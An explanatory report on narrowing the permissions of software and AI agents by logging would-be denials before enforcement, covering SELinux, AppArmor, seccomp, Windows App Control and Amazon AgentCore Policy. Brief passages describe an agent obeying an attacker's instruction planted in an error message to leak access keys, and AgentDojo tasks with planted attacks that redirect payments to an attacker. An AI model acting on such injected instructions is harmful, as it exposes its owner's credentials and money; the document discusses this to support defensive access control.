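# Narrowing the permissions of software agents in stages by logging denials first

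## What it means to log a denial before enforcing it

Access control decides what each program and user may do on a computer system. Tightening it on a running system is risky because a rule that is too strict stops work that people depend on. Administrators can lower the risk by testing the new rules first. The system checks every action against them and records the actions they would have blocked, but lets those actions go ahead. People read the record and correct the rules before the system enforces them.

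### Requests, permissions and policies

A request is an attempt by a program or a person to do something to a resource, such as reading a file or opening a network connection. Shen, Shan and Zhou, in *Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, describe a request by its subject (who is asking), action (what they want to do) and object (what they want to do it to). Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, imagined a wall around each object, with one door and a guard who checks everyone wanting to come in. A permission is the right to perform one kind of operation on one resource or class of resources, so reading a folder and writing to it take separate permissions. The policy is the set of rules the guard applies. If the policy does not allow a request, the result is a denial, and under enforcement the system blocks the request.

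Take an AI agent that repairs failing software builds. A build is the automatic process that turns source code into a working program, and it fails when, say, the code contains a mistake or a library it relies on has changed. The agent is a language model that works in a loop: it reads the error message, picks an action, looks at the result and picks another. Suppose its owner has given it permission to

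- read and write its own repository, the store of source code it is meant to repair
- run the repository's tests
- read a local package cache, a folder of libraries that the machine downloaded earlier
- fetch packages from a package registry, the server that distributes such libraries
- read other repositories in the same organisation
- read the user's home directory, which may also hold access keys and private documents.

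Editing the code and running the tests are plainly part of the job. Access to the home directory is harder to judge. Most repairs don't need it, but the settings file for the package registry may well be there.

### Why permissions end up too wide

The usual standard for a policy is the principle of least privilege. In Saltzer and Schroeder's wording, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was to limit damage. If the build-repair agent misreads an instruction, or obeys one that an attacker has planted in an error message, it can leak the access keys only if it can read them. They also pointed out that if fewer programs hold a privilege, fewer need auditing when someone misuses it.

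"The least set" sounds like one particular set, which is not always right. A sufficient permission set is any set with which a given task can be completed, and a task may have several: an agent that lacks a library might take it from the cache or from the registry. (For roughly 30 to 33% of the Microsoft Graph tasks in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026), no single smallest set exists.)

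The more basic difficulty is that nobody knows in advance which permissions a program needs. It calls libraries that call other libraries, and it may open some files only when an error occurs or at the end of the year. Even if someone knew every permission, listing them all would be tedious. *The Myth of Least Privilege (or why we love equivalence classes)* (2006) warns of an unwieldy number of rules and recommends treating similar objects alike, though it acknowledges that this conflicts with least privilege.

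People report a missing permission because something breaks, but a surplus permission doesn't interrupt their work, so it can go unreported. Saltzer and Schroeder noticed the same asymmetry in design mistakes. They wrote that a mechanism that wrongly refuses access fails in a way that "will be quickly detected", whereas wrongly allowed access "may go unnoticed in normal use". Shen and colleagues write that surplus access on servers can go unnoticed for months, until an attacker exploits it.

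The way people fix denials makes this worse. Shen and colleagues describe a case in which a user could not download a file from a server, and the server's log contained little more than "Permission denied". The administrator blindly tried several changes, some of which opened access to more users. The cause was a pattern in a single configuration setting. They cite an earlier finding that 38.1% of access-denied problems on administrators' forums and mailing lists ended in a change that granted too much. The study behind that figure, *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), traces many of these changes to trial and error. People post on forums when they are stuck, so the share among all denials may well be lower. Still, an administrator who widens access until the complaints stop has no signal for having gone too far.

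On GitHub, a site that hosts source code, a workflow is a file of instructions for jobs, such as building and testing a project, that run automatically when something happens in the repository. In *Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows*, Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues (2022) collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories, using activity records up to July 2021, and classed 99.8% of the workflows as over-privileged.

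At the time, GitHub gave every workflow write access to its repository by default. Only 900 of the workflows contained the field that changes the default, and 62% of those limited access to reading. The 99.8% is therefore the share of workflows that kept the default. Koishybayev and colleagues did not compare what each workflow could do with what it did, and some probably had a use for write access, since the sample came from repositories in which workflows had left visible activity. The figure is weak evidence about how many workflows held a permission they didn't need, but much better evidence that almost nobody narrows a setting that works. By default, GitLab, a competing site, did not let jobs write to the code it hosted. A developer who wanted that had to set up a key, so anyone who needed the permission would soon have found that it was missing.

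### The cycle

Logging denials before enforcing them gives the administrator the complaints without the breakage. It requires a log-only mode, a state in which the system evaluates a policy and records its denials but blocks nothing. The policy under test is the candidate policy, which is usually narrower than the one in force. A would-be denial is a request that went through but that the candidate policy would have blocked. For the build-repair agent, the work might go like this:

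1. The owner writes a candidate policy. It keeps everything except the other repositories and the home directory.
2. The system runs the candidate in log-only mode for an observation period, which may be a length of time or a number of runs. One run is one attempt by the agent at one repair (for an ordinary program, one execution). The old policy stays in force, so the agent can still read the home directory.
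3. The owner reads the would-be denials. Suppose that fifty runs have produced nine of them: eight reads of the registry settings file in the home directory, and one read of a folder of access keys.
4. The owner corrects the candidate. The settings file goes back in. The keys stay out, because the owner looks up the run in question and finds that the repair had no use for them.
5. The system enforces the corrected policy. From now on, an attempt to read the keys fails.
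6. The owner starts again with a narrower candidate, perhaps one without the package registry.

People have to read the log and correct the policy, and how well they do so depends on what the log contains. Shen and colleagues gave 32 administrators six real access-denied problems. With the software's original log messages, the administrators' fixes granted too much access 27 times. With messages that included the missing details of the denied request, this happened once. The study used enforced denials, but the lesson also applies to denials that are only logged. If an entry leaves out the name of the file an agent tried to read, the owner may allow access to the whole directory. Human review also matters because a log covers only part of what a policy must decide. *The Next 700 Policy Miners* (2019), a paper on software that derives policies from logs, leaves the administrator to decide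 on the kinds of request that rarely appear in the log.

Log-only mode adds no protection. If an attacker steers the agent to the access keys during the fifty runs, the attacker gets the keys and the new policy only logs the access. Until the owner enforces that policy, only the existing one limits the damage, and some systems can run both at once. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), a draft standard that websites use to restrict what a page may load in the browser, lets a site set each policy to either "enforce" or "report" and apply several policies to one page. A site can keep enforcing its current restrictions while it tests stricter ones.

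### Two places to start

The candidate policy in the example came from a broad working policy with some permissions removed. Another way is to start with a default-deny policy, which denies everything that no rule explicitly allows, and add allow rules. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended default deny as a design principle and credited E. Glaser with suggesting it in 1965. Android, the phone operating system, uses default deny in SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, and its documentation advises developers to refine their policies from the logged errors before enforcing them.

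If the candidate policy contains no allow rules, every request is logged as a would-be denial, so the log lists everything the program did. For the build-repair agent, that includes every source file it opened and every test it ran. The owner has to read through this long, mostly dull log and turn the legitimate entries into allow rules until few new legitimate entries appear.

When the owner removes permissions from a broad policy, the log records only requests that need a removed permission, so it is short. Starting from a broad policy is often the practical choice for a system already in use. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a common type of broad access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. Summarising the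 open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. An owner could remove the write tools in one candidate policy and access to the other repositories in the next.

The two approaches differ most in how they handle a permission that nobody thought about. Default-deny leaves it out, and someone will find out if the work needs it, whereas a policy narrowed from a broad one keeps it until someone thinks to remove it. Default-deny is safer for that reason, but it requires more work before anything runs under enforcement.

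### Two ways for a policy to be wrong

A false denial blocks a request that legitimate work needs. An excess permission is one that the policy grants although no legitimate work needs it. *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs* (2014) calls these under-assignments and over-assignments, and Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, call them under-provision and over-privilege leakage.

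A log of would-be denials can directly reveal only false denials, not excess permissions. Let *N* be the permissions that the work needs and *G* the permissions that the candidate policy grants. (If several sets of permissions would be sufficient for the task, let *N* be the one the owner has chosen.) False denials come from permissions that are in *N* but not in *G*, while excess permissions are in *G* but not in *N*. The log records only requests that fall outside *G*, so an entry may reveal a false denial, but somebody must first judge whether the work really needed the request. Requests covered by an excess permission produce no entries because the candidate allows them, so a candidate that allows everything would have an empty log.

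The owner repeats the cycle to find excess permissions indirectly. If the owner suspects that the agent doesn't need the package registry, the next candidate policy can leave it out, and the log will record each fetch as a would-be denial. Two hundred runs without a fetch would be some reason to call the permission excess, though the agent may still need a permission it hasn't used so far. This method also tests only the permissions that somebody has thought of removing.

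Measuring excess permissions directly requires testing the policy on requests that nobody made. Sharma and colleagues built a tool, Ajar, to do this for the defences between an agent and its tools. They tried it on AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, some with planted attacks. In one task, the agent reads a landlord's notice and raises a standing rent payment to 1,200. Ajar presents the defence with the calls this task needs and with others it doesn't, such as redirecting a different standing payment to an attacker's account or checking the account balance. The balance check is harmless, but the task doesn't need it, so allowing it counts as excess too.

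Over-privilege leakage is the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by possible harm, so a private, reversible read counts 1 and an irreversible action that involves money or a third party counts 27. Under-provision is the share of required calls that the defence denies. A defence can eliminate leakage by denying every call, or under-provision by allowing every call. Of the five defences that Sharma and colleagues tested, two differed by less than 0.009 in leakage but by 37 percentage points in the tasks completed. Ajar can label a call as unneeded because AgentDojo supplies a reference solution for every task. The owner of a working system has no reference solution and has to try to discover *N* from the log.

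### Fixed programs and adaptive agents

How well that works depends on what is making the requests. A fixed program's requests follow from its code, configuration and input. If it reads a settings file today, it will read it again under the same conditions, and a developer can find the line of code responsible. An adaptive agent chooses each action based on its goal and earlier results, including denials, so its requests may change once the system begins to block them. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, point out that with agents there is no fixed program to analyse, because the agent in effect writes a new one for each task, and that the right policy changes with the task. In their example, a user first asks an agent to comment on an issue in a project's issue tracker, which requires write access to the comment box, and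 then to summarise the same issue, which requires only read access. An agent may also request access it doesn't need. If the build-repair agent opens another repository to see how a colleague fixed the same error, the log records a would-be denial, even though the agent might have managed the repair just as well from the error message and the code in its own repository.

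## How systems record what a policy would have blocked

Several access-control systems have a log-only mode, but they monitor different things and record different details. An owner who relies on such a log needs to know what an entry contains and which requests never produce one. This section starts with SELinux because Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, documents SELinux log records field by field.

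### One request through SELinux

SELinux gives every process (a running program) and every file a label. The most important part of the label is the type, which is also called a domain when it belongs to a process. The Apache web server, for example, runs in the domain `httpd_t`. SELinux denies access by default, so a process can act on a file only if an allow rule names the process's domain, the file's type and the operation.

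The example in Red Hat's *Fixing Problems* is a file called `file1` in Apache's web folder. Its type is `samba_share_t`, the type for files that people share through Samba, a file-sharing program. When Apache tries to use the file, the following happens:

1. Apache asks the kernel, the core of the operating system, for the file's status information, such as its size and owner. Programs do this before they read a file.
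2. The kernel checks the ordinary Linux permissions, which the file's owner controls. If they refuse the request, it fails here, and no SELinux denial appears in the log.
3. The kernel looks for an SELinux rule that lets `httpd_t` read the status of a `samba_share_t` file, and finds none.
4. The kernel logs a denial.
5. In enforcing mode, the request fails with a "permission denied" error. In permissive mode, which is SELinux's name for log-only mode, the request succeeds and Apache carries on.

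In enforcing mode, the record could look like this (the values are illustrative, and two fields that identify the disk and the file's number on it are missing):

```
type=AVC msg=audit(1500000000.000:101): avc: denied { getattr }
for pid=4242 comm="httpd" path="/var/www/html/file1"
scontext=system_u:system_r:httpd_t:s0
tcontext=system_u:object_r:samba_share_t:s0 tclass=file
```

- `type=AVC` marks the entry as an SELinux decision. AVC stands for access vector cache, the kernel's store of recent decisions, and the `avc:` further along repeats it.
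- `msg=audit(...)` gives the time in seconds since the start of 1970 (here, a moment on 14 July 2017) and then the serial number of the event.
- `denied { getattr }` names the operation that the policy doesn't allow, which is reading the file's status information.
- `pid` and `comm` give the number of the process and the name of the program.
- `path` is the location of the file.
- `scontext` is the label of the process (the source) and `tcontext` the label of the file (the target). Each label consists of a user, a role, a type and a level.
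- `tclass` is the kind of object, in this case a file and not, say, a directory or a network socket.

The word `denied` appears in permissive mode too, even though the request went through, so newer records, like the sample in Red Hat's *Troubleshooting problems related to SELinux*, end with `permissive=0` or `permissive=1`. The kernel can also write a second record for the same event, with `success=no` or `success=yes`. Counting the lines that contain `denied` without checking these fields mixes blocked requests with would-be denials.

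Some records are less complete. In Red Hat's example of the same situation in permissive mode, the file appears only as `name="file1"`, without its folder. According to the Fedora Project's *How to debug SELinux issues*, recording full paths requires more extensive auditing, which is off by default for performance reasons. Similar gaps led the administrators in Shen and colleagues' experiment to grant too much access.

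Even a complete record needs interpretation. The file in the example had the wrong label, and Red Hat's first suggestion is to correct the label. An allow rule based on the record would also stop the error, but it would give Apache the same access to every other file with the Samba type.

### Permissive domains

At first, an administrator could only put a whole machine in SELinux's permissive (log-only) mode, so studying one program left every program on the machine without SELinux's protection. A permissive domain limits this mode to one type of process. For example, `semanage permissive -a httpd_t` makes Apache's domain permissive while SELinux keeps enforcing the rules for everything else. Red Hat recommends permissive domains for troubleshooting and for writing policies for new applications. For a new application, the administrator writes a minimal policy, marks the new domain as permissive,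 runs the application and collects the denials. A tool called audit2allow can then draft rules from them.

Permissive domains work better for new applications than for narrowing an existing policy, because SELinux enforces none of its rules, old or new, on processes in a permissive domain. To test a narrower policy for Apache this way, an administrator would load it and make `httpd_t` permissive. SELinux would then no longer stop Apache from doing even what the old policy prohibited, leaving only ordinary Linux permissions and any other safeguards. In the build-repair example, by contrast, the old policy stayed in force during the fifty runs.

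Red Hat's *Changing SELinux states and modes* warns that users and processes may label files incorrectly while the system is in permissive mode. Because SELinux bases its decisions on labels, those files can later lead to denials in enforcing mode that aren't due to a missing rule.

### What other systems record

The log-only records of AppArmor, seccomp and App Control for Business differ mostly in how precisely they describe the request. AppArmor is another access-control system for Linux. Seccomp is a Linux feature that restricts which system calls a program can make. System calls are a program's basic requests to the kernel, such as opening a file or starting another program. App Control for Business is Microsoft's system for deciding which software may run on Windows.

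| System | What the policy governs | What a log-only record identifies | How the record differs from an enforced denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| SELinux, permissive mode | Operations on labelled objects | Program, operation, both labels, usually the file's name or path | `permissive=1` instead of `permissive=0` |
| AppArmor, complain mode | Operations by a particular program | Program, profile, operation, path, kind of access | `ALLOWED` instead of `DENIED` |
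| Seccomp, log action | System calls | Process and system call | The filter's action is to log the call, not to block it |
| Windows App Control, audit mode | Which programs, scripts and installers may run | The file that ran, with details such as its signature | Event 3076 instead of 3077 (for programs) |

Suppose the build-repair agent runs on Linux and reads the folder of access keys. AppArmor would record the path, while SELinux would record the label and perhaps only the last part of the name. A seccomp filter can't distinguish this read from any other because it doesn't look up which file a call refers to, so a filter that lets the agent open files at all would log nothing. On Windows, App Control would also log nothing unless the agent had started a program outside the policy. Its log can help show, for example, whether repairs depend on a compiler that nobody has approved.

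#### AppArmor

AppArmor keeps the rules for each program in a profile, and an administrator can put one profile in complain mode while the others stay enforced. According to the AppArmor manual page *aa-complain* (2026), deny rules remain in force even in complain mode. The build-repair agent's owner could therefore write a deny rule for the access keys and log everything else, so that an attack during the observation period wouldn't reach the keys.

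Whether AppArmor enforces deny rules in complain mode has varied between versions. Boltz, in *deny rules not enforced in complain mode*, reported that a program in complain mode could create a file that a deny rule covered. Another developer later found that AppArmor on Ubuntu 20.04 did block the program, unless the profile also had the flag for extra auditing. An owner who relies on a deny rule during the observation period should first test that it blocks what it covers.

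#### Seccomp

With seccomp's log action, the kernel records a system call and then carries it out. The Linux kernel documentation recommends it to developers who want to learn which calls their application needs. If a program has several filters, the kernel applies the strictest result. The developers' note on the change that introduced the log action, in a copy hosted by DENX, ranks logging a call as slightly stricter than silently allowing it. A developer can therefore keep an existing filter in force and add a second one that logs the calls a narrower filter would block. A permissive domain can't test a narrowing without lifting the current restrictions.

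#### Windows

In audit mode, Windows lets programs run but logs those the policy would have blocked. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* lists one log for programs and another for scripts and installation packages, so an administrator who reads only the first will miss the scripts and packages. Microsoft's *Using Event Viewer with AppLocker* shows that AppLocker, an older Windows tool, similarly distinguishes would-be denials and also records programs that a rule allowed.

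Unlike would-be denials, records of allowed requests show which granted permissions a program has used, so the owner can look for unused ones and consider removing them. AppArmor can also log every operation that matches a rule, but its developers warn that the result is extremely noisy even for a single profile.

### What the log leaves out or distorts

#### Rules that suppress logging

SELinux policies can deliberately keep some denials out of the log with `dontaudit` rules, because programs and their libraries often probe for more access than they need. SELinux still blocks these requests in enforcing mode but allows them in permissive mode, in both cases without a record. A program might therefore depend on such access during the whole observation period and lose it when enforcement begins. The command `semodule -DB` temporarily disables the `dontaudit` rules. Red Hat advises care in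 deciding which of the newly visible denials to allow, since many of them are harmless probes the rules were meant to hide.

By default, AppArmor doesn't log what its deny rules block, so a program in complain mode can fail without an entry that explains why. An administrator can turn on logging for these denials. Seccomp's log action leaves a record only if a system-wide setting includes that action. AppArmor applies a profile when a program starts, and it can't confine a process that was already running without one. If an agent has been running since before its owner loaded the profile, an empty log may mean only that nobody restarted the agent.

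#### Repeated denials

In permissive mode, SELinux records a repeated denial only once. Smalley (2018) explains in *Re: SELinux logging problem* that after the kernel logs a denial, it adds the permission to its cached decision, so further requests that use the same cache entry produce no record. This keeps repeats from flooding the log. Reloading the policy, or switching to enforcing mode and back, empties the cache, so the next such denial is logged again.

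In a comment on the bug report *Typo in section 4.5* (Trieger, 2020), a developer showed the difference with a command that the policy didn't allow. Trying the command three times in each mode left six records in enforcing mode and one in permissive mode.

Rule (2015) noticed that a web application had created and changed many files but left few entries in the log. He built a test and found that permissive mode logged only the first denial for each combination of process type, target type, object class and permission. Later requests with the same combination counted as repeats and were not logged, even when he used different file names.

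This could mislead the owner of the build-repair agent. In the earlier example, the log had eight would-be denials for reads of the registry settings file and one for a read of the access keys. If the settings file and the keys had the same SELinux type, permissive mode could reduce all nine to a single record that named the settings file. The owner would see a reasonable request and allow it, and the new rule would also let the agent read the keys. Emptying the cache before every run would restore some of the repeated records, but if a run read both files, the second read could still go unrecorded.

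The number of records in permissive mode is a poor measure of how often a program needs a permission, because a request made once a month and one made every second may each leave a single record.

#### Dropped records

Records can also get lost before they reach the log. In a discussion that Spector (2015) started, *Switching to enforcing mode introduces new policy issues?*, Smalley explained that this can happen when the Linux audit system, which handles the records, reaches its limit on messages per second, when its queue fills faster than the logging program can empty it, or when the machine runs out of memory. He had seen it when developers started Android on new hardware and the early boot produced too many denials. The audit system records that it has lost messages, so an administrator can check for losses.

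Denial records are most likely to be lost when many denials occur at once, as they do under a candidate policy with almost no allow rules. The first log from such a policy may well be incomplete, and Smalley advised that catching everything sometimes takes several rounds.

#### Masking

Enforcing a policy can keep later denials out of the log. In Red Hat's example, an application tries to read the files in a directory, but the policy doesn't allow it to access the directory or the files. In enforcing mode, the kernel denies access to the directory and logs the denial, and the application stops. In permissive mode, the application goes on to read the files, and the log also shows the denials for those reads.

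One of the main reasons to have a log-only mode is that a single run can reveal several missing permissions. Under enforcement, as the DENX copy of the seccomp note describes, the kernel kills an application for a forbidden call, the developer adds the call to the filter and rebuilds the application, and the kernel kills it for the next one. If a program needs ten missing permissions in sequence, enforcement can take ten rounds to reveal them, whereas one run in log-only mode may reveal all ten.

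Permissive mode logs more different denials than enforcing mode, because the program gets further, but fewer copies of the same denial. The first difference comes from masking and the second from the suppression of repeats, and people confuse the two. Trieger reported Red Hat's manual as mistaken because it stated that permissive mode logs only the first denial and, two sentences later, that it logs one for each file, but both can happen.

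A log-only record can contain extra denials because the program continues after a step that enforcement would have blocked. If the program does not need access to a directory, the denials for files inside it all follow from one unwanted step, and the owner would be wrong to treat each as a separate need. Under enforcement, the program might have given up or done something else after being denied the directory.

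Enforcement might also lead to requests that never appear in log-only mode. Spector had corrected a policy until a machine started in permissive mode without a single denial. When he restarted it in enforcing mode, new denials appeared, mostly for searching directories. Smalley suggested that records might have been lost, or that a program or the kernel might have run different code after an enforced denial, and that code needed other permissions. He had seen the second happen before. Spector found no gaps in the serial numbers of his records, which makes lost records less likely but doesn't prove that different code ran. This was one person's machine, but it shows that a policy can produce no denials in permissive mode and still produce them when enforced.

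### Amazon's controls for agents' tool calls

The systems above work inside the operating system. AI agents often act through tools on other machines, such as a service that issues refunds, and the agent's own operating system can't monitor what those tools do. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy instead checks the agent's calls to the tools. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, made it generally available in March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). A gateway outside the agent's code checks the calls against rules written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language.

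This report calls the whole collection of rules a policy, but AWS calls each rule a policy and the collection a policy engine. Each rule either permits or forbids certain calls. The engine denies calls by default, so a call needs at least one rule that permits it. A single rule that forbids the call blocks it, however many others permit it, which AWS calls "forbid-wins".

#### Two settings with the same name

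AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode*, as it stood in August 2026, describes two settings that share the value `LOG_ONLY`.

The first applies to the whole engine and has two values, `LOG_ONLY` and `ENFORCE`. When the owner connects an engine to a gateway in `LOG_ONLY` mode, the engine still evaluates every call and records its decision, but the gateway does not act on it and blocks nothing. This resembles making a whole machine permissive in SELinux.

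The second setting applies to each rule individually and can be `ACTIVE` or `LOG_ONLY`. If the engine is in `ENFORCE` mode, the gateway still enforces the active rules while the engine evaluates the log-only rules on the same calls and records the results. This lets the owner test a change while keeping the existing protection, as a website can with W3C's "enforce" and "report" policies. If the engine is in `LOG_ONLY` mode, active rules don't block calls either.

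#### Matches and flips

AWS reports two main counts for each log-only rule. `LogOnlyMatches` is the number of calls the rule applied to. `LogOnlyDecisionFlips` is the number of calls whose decision would have changed if the rule had been active. To find the flips, the engine evaluates each log-only rule with all active rules but none of the other log-only rules.

Suppose the build-repair agent reads repositories through a tool behind such a gateway, and an active rule permits it to read any repository in the organisation. The owner adds a log-only rule that forbids reading any repository except the agent's own. Out of 1,000 calls, 40 concern other repositories and match the new rule. If another active rule already forbids 5 of those, only the other 35 would flip from allowed to denied, and these are the would-be denials.

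AWS treats the number of flips as the main signal for making a rule active and writes that "a sustained zero means promoting the policy will not block current traffic". How long the number must stay at zero is a separate problem.

#### Why a narrower permit never produces a flip

The owner might write the same change as a permit, because it seems natural to state what the agent may do. The new log-only rule would permit the agent to read its own repository, and the owner would plan to delete the broad permit later. What follows is inferred from AWS's description of how the engine evaluates rules; AWS doesn't state it explicitly.

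For a call *r*, let *P*(*r*) mean that some active permit matches it, *F*(*r*) that some active forbid matches it, and *Q*(*r*) that the new permit matches it. The engine allows the call if

*P*(*r*) and not *F*(*r*).

With the new permit active as well, the engine would allow it if

(*P*(*r*) or *Q*(*r*)) and not *F*(*r*).

The new permit is narrower than the broad one, so whenever *Q*(*r*) is true, *P*(*r*) is also true. "*P*(*r*) or *Q*(*r*)" is therefore equivalent to *P*(*r*), and the two decisions are identical for every possible call. The new rule would match 960 of the 1,000 calls without changing any decisions.

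That zero is correct, because adding the narrower permit blocks nothing. But it doesn't test the narrowing, which happens when the owner deletes the broad permit, because a rule's log-only setting tests only the effect of adding that rule. An owner who relied on the zero, activated the narrower permit and deleted the broad one would block 35 calls that had been going through.

To get a meaningful count of flips, the owner has to write the narrowing as a forbid rule. If *G*(*r*) means that the new forbid matches the call, the decision becomes

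*P*(*r*) and not *F*(*r*) and not *G*(*r*),

and it differs from the old one exactly when the existing rules allow a call that the new rule forbids. It's safer to forbid everything except the agent's own repository than to list the other repositories, since a list would miss a repository that someone created the next day.

The owner could work around this in two ways. One is to search the traces, AWS's detailed records of individual calls, for allowed calls that the narrower permit did not match. This takes more work than reading a counter. The other is to delete the broad permit, make the narrower one active and put the whole engine in `LOG_ONLY` mode. The log would then correctly show which calls would be denied, but the gateway would enforce nothing in the meantime.

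#### Limits of the counts

The evaluation of log-only rules can be incomplete for a call, so some flips may be missing. A third count, `LogOnlyEvalIncomplete`, shows when this happens, and an owner should check it before trusting a flip count of zero. The lists of matching and flipping rules also stop at 1,000 entries per call, which matters only if there are a very large number of log-only rules. The engine evaluates these rules separately, so a call that two overlapping forbids would block counts as a flip for each, and adding up their flips overstates how many calls they would block together.

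Some forbid rules depend on a score. AWS's example forbids calls in which a content filter's confidence that the text is violent exceeds 0.7. The log can contain the score itself, so the owner can compare several thresholds using the same traffic. AWS is unclear about which scores it records. Its instructions refer to a score for every request, but its definition of the metric covers only requests that the rule matched. If the definition is right, the log for a rule with a threshold of 0.7 would contain no lower scores, so the owner couldn't use it to judge whether 0.65 would be better.

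The gateway also records only the calls that pass through it. If the agent used a tool to run a repository's tests, and one of the tests read the access keys, AgentCore would record a permitted call to the test tool. The read would appear, if anywhere, in the log of the machine that ran the tests.

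## How logged denials are turned into rules

A log entry describes one event, but a rule applies to every future request of a certain kind, so whoever writes the rule has to decide how broadly it should apply. SELinux and AppArmor both come with tools that draft rules from the log, but these drafts can allow much more than the logged request.

### One SELinux denial through audit2allow

The example in Red Hat's *Allowing Access* is a denial for certwatch, a program that warns about expiring website certificates. It tried to write to a directory called `cache`, and SELinux blocked it. The log record contains the type of the process (`certwatch_t`), the type of the directory (`var_t`), the object class (`dir`) and the operation (`write`). The administrator then turns to audit2allow:

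1. `audit2allow -w -a` prints the reason for the denial, which is that the policy has no rule allowing this request.
2. `audit2allow -a` prints the missing rule: `allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;`
3. `audit2allow -a -M mycertwatch` packages the rule as a policy module.
4. `semodule -i mycertwatch.pp` loads the module, and the rule takes effect.

The rule keeps only four details from the record. It leaves out the directory's name because SELinux's allow rules refer to types, not names. Certwatch may now write to every directory of type `var_t`. According to Red Hat's *Fixing analyzed SELinux denials*, `/srv`, where some administrators keep their websites, also has this type, and new files and directories inside it inherit the type. A rule created after a blocked write to a cache therefore also covers website folders. Ordinary Linux permissions would hardly have limited certwatch either,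 because it was running as root, the Linux account that has full privileges.

The same rule may also allow too little. Creating something in a directory requires further permissions, such as `add_name`, and enforcing mode may have kept denials of these from being logged. ManKier's *audit2allow* manual page says only that the drafted rules "might have allowed those operations to succeed". It adds that some denials require other changes, such as to a constraint, which audit2allow can't draft.

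### Repairs to try before adding a rule

Red Hat advises against using audit2allow as the first response to a denial. It recommends checking first for a wrong label, and then for a change to the program's configuration that SELinux has not been configured to allow.

Suppose an administrator moves a website from its usual folder to `/srv/myweb`. The files there have the type `var_t`, so SELinux stops Apache from reading them. A rule drafted from these denials would let Apache read every file of that type. It is better to register `/srv/myweb` as web content with `semanage fcontext` and apply the new label with `restorecon`. The existing rule for web content then covers the site, and Apache gains no access to anything else in `/srv`.

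Drafting a rule can have worse results when the denial comes from a wrong label. If a user moves a web page out of a home directory with `mv`, the page may keep the type for home-directory files, `user_home_t`, and SELinux will then deny Apache access to it. A rule drafted from that denial would let Apache read files of that type in every user's home directory, as far as ordinary Linux permissions allow, though the page only needed a new label.

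Other denials are better handled by changing a setting than by adding a rule. SELinux has booleans, which are named switches for parts of the policy. For example, `httpd_can_network_connect_db` lets Apache connect to a database. A boolean may allow more than the logged request, but the policy's developers chose what it allows, and an administrator can easily find it and turn it off. A setting can also handle a denied network port. If Apache is set to use port 9876, the denial lists a general port type, so a rule drafted from it would open other ports of that type too. With `semanage port`, the administrator can add just port 9876 to the ports for web servers.

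Sometimes the policy does lack a rule, for example because a new version of a database program does something the policy's developers didn't foresee. Red Hat recommends audit2allow for this case. Even then, according to the ManKier page, a new type or domain is often better than the drafted rule. If the build-repair agent's registry settings file shared a type with the access keys, for instance, the owner could give the settings file its own type and allow the agent to read only that type.

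### One AppArmor event through aa-logprof

AppArmor's rules name paths, so a rule can cover exactly one file. It can cover more with wildcards, where `*` matches any name within a directory and `**` also matches names in its subdirectories. The tool aa-logprof goes through the logged events, prompts the administrator about each one and updates the profile.

SUSE's *Building profiles from the command line*, from another company that sells a version of Linux, shows an event in which a file server called vsftpd reads `/y2k.jpg`. The administrator can choose among these rules:

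| Rule | What vsftpd may read |
|---|---|
| `/y2k.jpg` | This picture |
| `/*.jpg` | Every JPEG picture in the same directory |
| `/*` | Every file in the same directory |
| `/**.jpg` | Every JPEG picture in the directory and all directories below it |
| `/**` | Every file in the directory and all directories below it |

Nothing in the log requires a broader rule than the first. SUSE still recommends a broad one, because the server is meant to hand out the files in its area. For write access, SUSE advises more caution with wildcards.

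The path in this event is misleading. Part of vsftpd runs confined to one directory, which it treats as the root of the file system, so the picture appears as `/y2k.jpg`. For any part of the server that runs outside that directory, `/**` would match every file on the machine.

A rule needs a wildcard when part of the path changes each time. In another event in the same guide, Apache reads `/var/run/nscd/dbSz9CTr`. The end of the name looks randomly generated, so a rule for that exact path probably wouldn't match next time. aa-logprof suggests `/var/run/nscd/*` instead.

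The tool's defaults favour wide rules. According to the manual page AppArmor's *aa-logprof*, if there are any wildcard suggestions, the shortest is preselected, and for events from complain mode (AppArmor's log-only mode) the default answer is to allow. An administrator who keeps pressing Enter will therefore accept wildcards throughout. Pressing G widens the selected path step by step:

- `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/baz.gif`
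- `/usr/share/themes/foo/bar/*`
- `/usr/share/themes/foo/**`
- `/usr/share/themes/**`

When the administrator accepts a broad rule, aa-logprof deletes the narrower rules that the broad rule covers. The profile no longer shows which files the program requested, and anyone who wants to narrow it later needs the old log or a new observation period.

When a program starts another, the administrator has to decide which restrictions the second one gets. SUSE's example is a mail program that opens long messages in `less`, a text viewer. `less` can start other programs, including `rpm`, which installs software. If `less` inherits the mail program's profile, it can't start `rpm` unless that profile allows it. If `less` runs unconfined, AppArmor doesn't restrict it at all. This choice can matter more than any wildcard for an agent that starts compilers and tests.

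### Prohibitions that a drafted rule must not break

SELinux policies can contain `neverallow` rules, which state that no allow rule may grant a certain permission. A simple one in Android's source code is

`neverallow * init:process ptrace;`

One policy rule prohibits every process from using `ptrace`, a way of inspecting and controlling another process, on `init`, the process that starts the rest of the system. If a developer's log contains a denial of this kind and audit2allow turns it into an allow rule, the compiler refuses to produce a policy, according to a comment in policy files hosted by Google. The developer then has to find out why the program made the request.

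The prohibition only helps if something checks it, and *neverallow rules* (Smalley, 2019) explains when that happens. Android checks the rules when developers build the policy and again during device certification. Fedora and Red Hat Enterprise Linux check them when their developers build the policy package, but the check covers only the rules in that package, so a module that an administrator drafts from a log is normally installed without this check.

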